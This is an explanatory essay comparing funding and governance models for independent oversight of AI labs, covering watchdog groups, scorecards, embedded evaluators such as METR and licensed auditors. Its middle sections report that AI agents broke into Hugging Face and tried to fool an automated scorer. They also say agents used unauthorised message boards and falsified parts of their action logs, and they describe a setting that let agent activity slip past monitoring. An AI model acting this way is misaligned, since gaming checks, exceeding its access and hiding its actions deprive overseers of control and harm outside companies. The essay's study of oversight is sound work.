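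A member-funded AI watchdog could copy much of this. It could pay for a normal subscription under a name the lab did not recognise, ask the model questions that customers typically ask, and publish the results without showing them to the lab first. It could also refuse the lab's advertising and free credits. Such tests would help check, for example, whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or whether a lab has kept a promise about how its product treats children.

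An AI lab has more control over its product after a sale than the manufacturer of a washing machine, which cannot change the machine, watch a test of it or take it back. The lab can change a model overnight, so another tester may be unable to repeat the result. It can also see the questions arriving at its servers, which may reveal that the customer is a tester, and it can close the account.

A subscription also gives a watchdog access only to what the lab sells. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and a member-funded watchdog could not have bought access to those tests, however many members it had. Models that anyone can download are much more like a washing machine that a tester has bought, because a watchdog can keep a copy on its own computers and run the same test again a year later, whether or not the developer likes the results.

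## The case for donor-funded watchdogs outside the labs

A few donors can get a watchdog running in weeks, whereas a member-owned one may need years to recruit enough members to pay its staff. Supporters of donor funding think speed matters because labs change their models and policies so often. They want a small body that takes nothing from the labs and works from public documents and insiders' accounts. If a lab publishes a weak safety policy, such a body can explain its flaws the next day, because it has no contract for the lab to cancel and has not promised to keep quiet. But it can only criticise what the lab publishes or somebody leaks.

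### Catching companies that change their promises

The Midas Project, an American watchdog that started in 2024, had one full-time employee and got through its first months on less than $25,000. The hypothetical watchdog with three staff would spend $25,000 in one month. The Midas Project's first major campaign demanded that Cognition, a startup that makes AI coding agents, adopt a safety policy based on testing for dangerous abilities. Cognition released an acceptable use policy. The Midas Project's founder admitted that the campaign had not yet been strong enough.

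Much of the group's later work is closer to record-keeping. The group saves copies of AI companies' policies and compares them with later versions to log what changed. A company can rewrite a web page without telling anyone, and a dated copy proves what it used to promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous limits, a finding that requires the old wording as evidence.

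The Midas Project also tracks the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to publish a framework for managing severe risks. It is easy to check whether a company has published one, but much harder to judge whether the framework would prevent harm.

*The OpenAI Files*, which the Midas Project published in June 2025 with another campaign group, the Tech Oversight Project, collects company records, lawsuits, news reports and former employees' statements about how OpenAI is run. Most of this was already public. The collection is still useful, because a journalist can find in an afternoon what might otherwise take weeks, though readers should remember that critics of OpenAI chose what went into it. (OpenAI later subpoenaed the Midas Project.)

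The Midas Project refuses direct contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. The ban does not clearly cover a foundation whose founder owns shares in a lab, but the group says it may also turn down any gift that could reasonably compromise it. The group was still active in late 2026. In *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, the writer Leighton Woodhouse says he now makes YouTube videos for it, and asks his readers to watch on YouTube because early views help with the site's algorithm. Google owns YouTube, so the group depends on the owner of a leading AI lab to reach viewers.

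### How a scorecard turns conduct into a number

Scorecards let people compare companies without reading hundreds of documents, but the final score doesn't show the many decisions behind it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published enough of their working in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* to show what those decisions are. They are university researchers rather than a watchdog, but they worked as an outside watchdog would.

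The White House obtained eight promises from AI companies in 2023, on matters such as testing models and reporting their limitations. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. The promises were vague, so researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. For each question, a company got one point if its documents showed that the answer was yes, and zero if the researchers found no such evidence.

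Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 76%. This is only moderate agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

Meta's point for protecting children shows how much judgement the scoring takes. Meta earned it by working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps without deducting anything for conduct that had the opposite effect, but another scorer could reasonably have given Meta zero.

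The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model. The average score on this promise was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These 11 may still have good security that they prefer not to describe, and some of the 16 signatories largely do not develop models. But for each of the three questions about weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more.

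The average score was 52%, but it would be 46% without the four questions on watermarking, which means marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them. Many companies got full credit on those questions because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

The ranking also depends on how much each question counts. Google and Microsoft scored as follows:

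| Promise | Points available | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by simulated attack | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Watermarking | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 2 |
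| **Total** | **30** | **23 (77%)** | **22 (73%)** |
| **Average of the eight promises** | | **72%** | **74%** |

Google scores higher than Microsoft if every question has equal weight, but lower if every promise does. When promises are weighted equally, each of the two questions about rewards for outsiders makes up one sixteenth of the total, while each of the seven about public reporting makes up one fifty-sixth. Microsoft's extra point for rewarding outsiders therefore counts three and a half times as much as Google's extra point for public reporting.

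Neither method is obviously right. Counting questions equally gives public reporting the most weight only because the White House listed more things to report, while a bug bounty gets a lot of weight if promises are counted equally. A two-point gap between companies means little under either method.

Publishing every score also lets readers catch mistakes by redoing the sums. The article's text gives Microsoft 83%, level with OpenAI, but Microsoft's scores in the tables add up to 73%.

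### One person's scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman launched *AI Lab Watch* in 2024 with no funding and no organisation behind him. The site graded frontier labs on what he thought they should do to prevent extreme risks. Readers quickly found problems with the criteria, and he accepted several of their points.

Some readers thought Stein-Perlman's security scores were backwards, because Google had far more experience of protecting valuable systems than OpenAI or Anthropic. He shared that impression, but said he could not find objective criteria that would capture Google's strengths from public information. Others complained that he marked down labs for letting anyone download their models, even if they had weighed the risks first. He agreed that this was a flaw, but warned that covering every nuance would make the site harder to follow.

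One critic thought the site gave too much weight to AI escaping human control and too little to other dangers, such as biological weapons. A lab got twice as many points for having someone work on supervising very capable AI as for testing its models with simulated attacks, which is easier to verify. The critic also objected to giving points for promises that a company could easily break. Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful but disputed some of the facts.

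The same critic was surprised that Microsoft had scored only 1% for risk assessment, reasoning that it must be checking for these hazards because it had signed the White House commitments. That argument looks weak now, because Wang and colleagues later found public evidence for only one of the three points on testing by simulated attack for Microsoft. The company may have done more in private, but its signature alone is poor evidence that it did.

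Stein-Perlman did his best work when he read promises closely. A reader objected that he had given OpenAI no credit for committing 20% of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI. Using only the text of the announcement, he pointed out that OpenAI had promised 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Because labs' computing power was growing so fast, that could be a small share of OpenAI's total by the end of the four years.

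But somebody has to keep a scorecard up to date. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, so it misses Anthropic's later decision to weaken its commitment to pause. A visitor could easily mistake its old scores for current ones. Nobody forced him to stop, and he had said at the start that he would keep spending most of his time on the project only if the response justified it. When a watchdog consists of one unpaid person, its work ends if that person loses interest.

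He had also predicted that someone else would soon build a scorecard that attracted more attention, and the Future of Life Institute has done so. Its index uses his list of the labs' safety research, and the institute now has to add anything published since he stopped updating it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It publishes its index twice a year. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

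The institute's staff gather evidence from public documents and news reports, and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A+ to F in six areas. The experts include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Experts grade only the areas they know. The institute averages their grades in each area, then averages the six results.

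| Company | Grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer questions, but answering also helps directly, because it gives the experts evidence they would not otherwise see and is itself one of the 37 indicators. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished a hundredth of a point apart, so the survey could have decided which came fifth. Elon Musk's xAI, which had answered before, did not answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh.

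Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could take safety seriously and still oppose a ban, so this indicator partly measures agreement with the institute. It probably has little effect on the overall grades, but it gives a company with a bad grade an easy excuse to dismiss the index.

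Outsiders cannot work out how much either indicator mattered, because each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can redo Wang and colleagues' sums, but they have to trust the index's panel. The advantage of a panel is that experts can recognise an impressive-looking policy that would not bind anybody, which a yes-or-no question about whether the policy exists would miss.

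Letter grades also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but its score fell only 0.03 from the 2.31 it received in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Meta's rise from sixth to fourth reflects a larger change, and the institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework. It is hard to know whether the index contributed to this change, because American and European legal deadlines were approaching at the same time.

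Scorecards attract attention. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the companies' weakened commitments and gave the grades further down, so the index helped publicise a finding that matters more than the ranking. Wang and colleagues also cite Kogen's research on an older ranking of technology and telecommunications companies. Kogen interviewed companies and campaigners and found that the ranking gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use.

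That summer tested what outsiders can learn from public evidence. The July index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, though with only a C+, and later that month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The index had also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using its models internally before it used them widely. This advice was good and close to the problem that followed, but it was general and drawn mostly from what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

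### Paying reporters to cover AI

Many newsrooms cannot afford reporters who specialise in AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which launched in 2022, pays early-career journalists to work at established outlets, including Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* listed the centre as active in July 2026.

In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the story's author. Tarbell's donors included the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned. OpenAI objected to the funding rather than the reporting, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

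The article may well have been accurate, but OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure. NBC should have told readers from the start that an organisation in the story had helped to fund the programme that paid the article's author. This would have been easy to do and would have left OpenAI with much less to complain about.

Tarbell says it never directs coverage and that its fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. People familiar with the arrangements at several outlets told Semafor's Tani that the fellows answer to the editors there. A critical Washington Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, also reports the centre's claim that it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, regardless of ideology. Tani notes that fellows have broken real news, some of it critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but he still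 thinks editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor itself briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

Tarbell also runs its own publication, Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up that foundation to give away their fortune. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, an AI safety group, for hiding the donors behind at least $5.5 million in political money. This is encouraging because Tarbell's donors probably sympathise with that group's aims, though investigating Coefficient Giving itself would be a much harder test.

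### A small circle of donors

Civic Tech Field Guide lists 11 donors to Tarbell since 2023. About half come from one circle of funders who worry about catastrophic risks from AI or support effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Tarbell seems well protected against losing any one donor, but several could leave together if opinion in that circle turned against paying for journalism. The money is also not fully separate from the labs, since Tani describes Coefficient Giving as having ties to Anthropic.

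The field is small enough to make outside checks difficult. When Tani asked a leading thinker on ethics in nonprofit media about the NBC case, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) shows that other foundations will pay for independent work on AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded it in 2021, a year after her job at Google ended in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Its early funders included the MacArthur Foundation and the Ford Foundation, whose money Indymedia had refused. DAIR does research with the communities that AI affects. It has worked on the Data Workers' Inquiry, for example, in which people who label training data and moderate content investigate their own workplaces.

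These workers know things that a lab's published safety framework would almost certainly leave out, such as what contractors earn and what they have to look at all day. DAIR can learn this without asking a lab for access. The workers take a risk by talking, because many have signed confidentiality agreements and could lose their jobs.

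## The case for evaluators working inside the labs

Workers who talk to researchers usually know only their own part of the company. Supporters of embedded assessment want labs to agree to let outside evaluators work inside them. They argue that the most important evidence about a lab is private, so a monitor should accept conditions that a newspaper would refuse, as long as it keeps the right to publish what it finds.

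OpenAI's figures for its own monitoring are a good example of what outsiders miss. The company had reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic went unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A watchdog relying on the published figure would probably have given OpenAI the highest rating for coverage.

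METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic found similar gaps before they caused any known harm. Its employee discovered that changing a single setting could mislabel an AI agent's activity and make the monitoring system much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The system also missed the work of subagents, agents that other agents start. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours of hearing about it.

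### What METR accepts and what it refuses

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It tests models, investigates incidents and reviews companies' claims about their own safety. In 2026, for example, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report.

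METR's early work with labs gave the public very little. All of it was done under confidentiality agreements, and METR had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. METR warned in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude.

METR's terms have improved a lot since then. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and studied non-public information about how the companies used them. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control over the public version.

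In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. A company's press office would be very unlikely to publish that. But Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers cannot tell exactly where evidence is missing.

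METR's funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations that employees of frontier labs make or direct. Its earlier position was less strict. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

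METR has grown while refusing the labs' money. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may take years to pay what they committed. Still, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it could probably survive the loss of several donors.

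METR does accept free use of the labs' models, which can be worth a lot of money. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to one developer's public models and over three weeks used up about $600,000 in credits, enough to fund the three-person watchdog described earlier for two years. METR (2026) explains that it failed to notice partly because it was not paying for the credits, so spending had no natural limit.

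A lab could stop these gifts at any time. METR could now afford to replace many of them, at least for models on public sale, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model or a lab's internal records. Its funding rules therefore remove its financial dependence on labs, which is easier to end than its dependence on them for access.

Access also gives METR secrets to protect. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved receive its most sensitive information about unreleased models, and they discuss it using codenames. In May 2026, hackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive material from models. METR believes the hackers did not get any of it, but a leak could have given every lab a reason to stop sharing.

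METR showed its account of both incidents to several of the AI companies it works with, made minor wording changes in response, and then published it. This was reasonable, since the companies' information had been at risk, but it also shows how an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets can end up consulting them about its own announcements.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face incident, and limited the investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist did the work and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

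For *Brief independent investigation*, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and let them question its staff. The investigators took no payment, but they needed AI to read so much material, which used roughly $400,000 in credits. A reader commenting on the copy on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety discuss research, says OpenAI paid for the credits.

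The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many of those using the message board had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat.

Most usefully, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised OpenAI's earlier account as a break-in to steal the solutions to a test. The difference matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer. Outsiders could hardly have worked out the agents' aim without access to their reasoning.

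The agreement left out many of the questions the public would most like answered. Among these, Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, lists how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach extended and how the company plans to prevent another one. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation was not meant to cover either.

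The evidence the investigators did receive also had gaps. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, although all the examples the investigators saw were small tests.

The AI that helped with the analysis was another weakness. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, the AI analysing a transcript failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators caught this mistake and found no sign that it was intentional, but they could not have checked every transcript so closely in six days.

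OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. To protect themselves, the investigators stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions other than the redactions they note. This is better than the arrangement for METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. CNA reported that the pilot's terms did not let the evaluators disclose redactions independently.

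Wijk and colleagues also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. Most of these edits may have been improvements, and the investigators were open about making them. But readers can't compare the final wording with the draft, so they have to trust the investigators' judgement about which suggestions to accept.

### What a better agreement would contain

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has set out minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should have full editorial control over their reports. They should disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or rewards that depend on what they find.

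The Hugging Face investigation did well on financial independence because OpenAI paid no fee, but less well on editorial freedom because OpenAI had such a broad right to redact. Even full editorial control would have limited value without enough access and time, since an evaluator who is free to publish anything may not know enough to say anything useful. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have restricted what evaluators can learn about their models and demanded results on extremely short deadlines.

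Charnock and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for fixing these problems. They want evaluators to cover at least three subjects:

- whether a lab's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its internal agents, and whether someone acts on the warnings
- whether the restrictions on those agents work
- whether models keep behaving as their developers intend throughout training and use, and whether current methods for ensuring this will work on more capable models

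Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the lab's own risk assessors. If the risk assessors can read a set of internal messages, the evaluator can ask to read them too. This standard is sensible because an outsider often doesn't know what to ask for. The lab would grant requests for more information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell the evaluator.

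Equal access would not have solved every problem at OpenAI. The investigators could not question the main model behind the attack because, OpenAI told them, its own researchers could not use it either. The company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. An agreement would need a separate rule requiring the lab to preserve evidence and give investigators access to it.

The lab and the evaluator would agree on the main terms before work began. These would cover access, the handling of secrets, conflicts of interest and legal protection, which could include a promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed limits. The agreement would also preserve the evaluators' rights as whistleblowers. Settling the terms early matters because a lab may become less willing to accept scrutiny once the evaluator has found something embarrassing.

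| | Charnock and colleagues' proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | At least three broad areas of risk | Seven questions, mostly about one week |
| Length | Continuous | Six days on site |
| Access | Equal to that of comparable employees | Transcripts and conversations with staff, but not the main model |
| Redaction | Sensitive information only | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
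| Publication | A detailed report at least every three months | One detailed report |

The proposal would also make a named senior employee responsible for the lab's response when an evaluator finds a problem. If the problem was serious or the response was poor, the evaluator could take it to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to eventually be able to go to the government in the worst cases, though they accept that labs may not agree to this while the arrangement is voluntary.

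The lab would also have to publish a reply saying which recommendations it accepted, when it would carry them out, and why it rejected the others. It would then have to report on its progress. This would make it harder for a lab to praise an evaluation in a press release and then ignore it. Anthropic's quick repair after METR's pilot was encouraging, but METR's report describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal.

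In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published its own account on the same day the investigators published theirs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the investigators' work informed its analysis. But the investigators did not see OpenAI's account before it came out, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

### The labs' promises and contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on a continuing basis, with desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not go as far.

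Amodei's pledge allowed Anthropic to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive information, as well as other companies' secrets, but not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive information is the weak point. Evidence that a safety system does not work could easily drive away a lab's customers, so the lab could argue that the exception covered almost any serious criticism. A good agreement would need to define the term narrowly or let somebody else settle disputes.

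Anthropic then arranged for employees of Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models act in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying for this work directly. This is a client-pays model, in which an organisation chooses and pays its own examiner. Anthropic said the work was important and urgent enough to justify this, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

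Urgency is a fair reason to start with Accenture, and a large firm can supply staff that a small nonprofit may not have. But the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's advice to avoid significant commercial ties, because Accenture stands to lose income if Anthropic dislikes its conclusions. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own money to try out "elements" of embedded evaluation. If Anthropic disliked METR's conclusions, METR would lose access but no fee.

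In October, shortly after dismissing three employees, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with assessors. Two of the three linked their dismissal to how they had communicated with evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four outside assessors described earlier. This was real progress from a six-day investigation of one incident, although the critics quoted by Boise State Public Radio objected that the assessors still lacked some of the access an employee would have.

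### Access that a lab can take back

METR does not depend on labs for money, but it can still lose access to their offices. One LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI could respond to a report it disliked by limiting future access, withdrawing free credits or inviting nobody to investigate the next incident. Kalkar and colleagues make the same argument about the whole field, which they say relies on the goodwill of a few companies. In their view, calling evaluators "embedded" helps make evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal.

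Even without a threat from the lab, an evaluator who hopes to return next year might describe a serious failure as a "limitation" or leave a doubtful accusation out of the report. Nobody outside the lab could tell whether she had been careful or timid. There is no evidence that Wijk and colleagues did this, and they published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, but a single report can't show how evaluators will behave after years of wanting to be invited back.

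Evaluators can reply that refusing access on these terms would have left the public with only OpenAI's version of the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their investigation but still called it an excellent precedent. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to keep systematic records of incidents and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

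METR's history lends some support to this reply. It began with no right to disclose its findings, and a few years later it was publishing unwelcome conclusions about four large companies without giving them editorial control. Because METR is funded by donors, it could keep paying its staff if OpenAI ended its access. It could also continue working with other labs and tell the public that OpenAI had shut it out, which would embarrass OpenAI, especially if its competitors were still hosting evaluators.

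Written terms would help too, because a lab that has promised access for a year would have to break an agreement to stop an investigation halfway through. But the lab could still refuse to sign another agreement the following year. Some contracts might contain an exit clause, which would let the lab withdraw before the evaluator published anything. Charnock and colleagues discuss such clauses as a way to persuade reluctant labs to take part, but they recognise that a lab could use one to hide the worst findings. They recommend guarantees that a lab cannot block publication.

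The reply is therefore strongest while labs want to look trustworthy and weakest when a lab has something serious to hide. Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with the resident inspectors in American nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses, but the comparison also supports their critics. An American slaughterhouse cannot kill animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so a company that sent its inspector home would have to stop slaughtering, whereas a lab that sends its evaluators home can go on training models.

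## The case for licensed bodies paid through a compulsory fee

Supporters of a compulsory system want governments to require evaluations of AI labs, license the evaluators, and charge labs for the work without letting them choose who does it. Such a law could give evaluators the kind of power over a lab that a federal inspector has over a slaughterhouse. Supporters expect labs to stop cooperating voluntarily once an evaluator finds something damaging, and they doubt that donors will fund evaluations indefinitely.

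Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public heard about the hacking by AI models in the summer of 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose it. This is not quite right about OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity and could have reported it. Anthropic's case supports their argument better. Its models broke into three outside companies, and Anthropic found out only months later, when it reviewed its records. If Anthropic had not disclosed the break-ins, the public might still not know about them.

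### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI, theft of models or data, and harms that emerge from wide use, such as addiction to chatbots. For each, auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The licensed bodies would examine the company as a whole, because an accurate verdict on one product can still mislead people about the company. A lab keeps many models at once, including unfinished ones that only its staff use. An audit of its main chatbot could be right in every detail and miss the lab's most dangerous system. A verdict can also go out of date within days if the lab relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. And a lab may guard its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed to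 theft, in which case a thief could run the model without the service's safeguards.

Audits vary in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system to test, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
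| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Internal safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

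Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain. Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost as much as the hypothetical three-person watchdog spends in a year.

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and want the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already do AAL-1 audits and might manage AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They expected AAL-3 and AAL-4 to take until 2027 at the earliest, even with large investments.

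At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They might report "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" based on only a few weeks of tests on one system. AAL-2 should catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked results. Compulsory examination matters most for a lab that sets out to deceive its auditors, but neither level would reliably catch one.

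### Keeping auditors independent

Brundage and colleagues suggest rules that would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a lab they audit. People would have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving between a lab and an audit firm, in either direction. Audit firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and their fees could not depend on an audit's result.

An audit firm should also avoid relying on one client for much of its income. Other industries often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues do not choose a figure, because there may be too few frontier developers for these limits to work. Their concern is justified, since a firm that audited all nine companies in the AI Safety Index for equal fees would get about 11% of its income from each, exceeding a 10% limit even with almost the whole market as clients. It could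 get under the limit by auditing other businesses too, but that is much easier for a big accounting firm than for a small specialist evaluator.

Even with a cap, an auditor may go easy on a company that could hire another auditor next year. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require someone other than the company to pay for AAL-3 audits. They list insurers, industry levies and regulator-run pools as possible sources but recommend none of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

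Miles Brundage, the lead author, left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years and then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits and works on standards for them but does no audits itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that at its launch in January, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, current and former non-executive employees of frontier labs, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards auditors could check.

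Fathom is another donor. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, is one of the two writers who warned about labs evaluating themselves, and ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Fathom as the sponsor of the state's verification bill. The campaign for licensed examiners therefore depends on a fairly small group of backers, as the donor-funded watchdogs do. It helps that AVERI does not sell the audits it wants governments to require.

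### A fund that assigns the examiner

Kalkar and colleagues go further than Brundage and colleagues by saying who should pay. In November 2026 they proposed a compulsory pooled fund. One example they use to show how it would work is a company that sells schools an AI tutor built on a frontier lab's model.

1. **The fee.** Lawmakers decide which uses of AI are risky enough to need an independent examination. The companies involved pay in advance, and the fee rises with the work, for example if a model has changed a lot. A public body approves the fees and the fund's budget.
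2. **The licence.** A designation body licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) for particular kinds of work. An IVO with a licence to examine classroom tutors could not automatically go on to test cyberattack abilities.
3. **The assignment.** A separately governed administrator holds the money and invites IVOs to bid. Each bid is a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence the IVO will need. A committee rules out the technically weak plans before it compares prices, and may rotate the work among the rest. The tutoring company can object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot ask for one it likes better.
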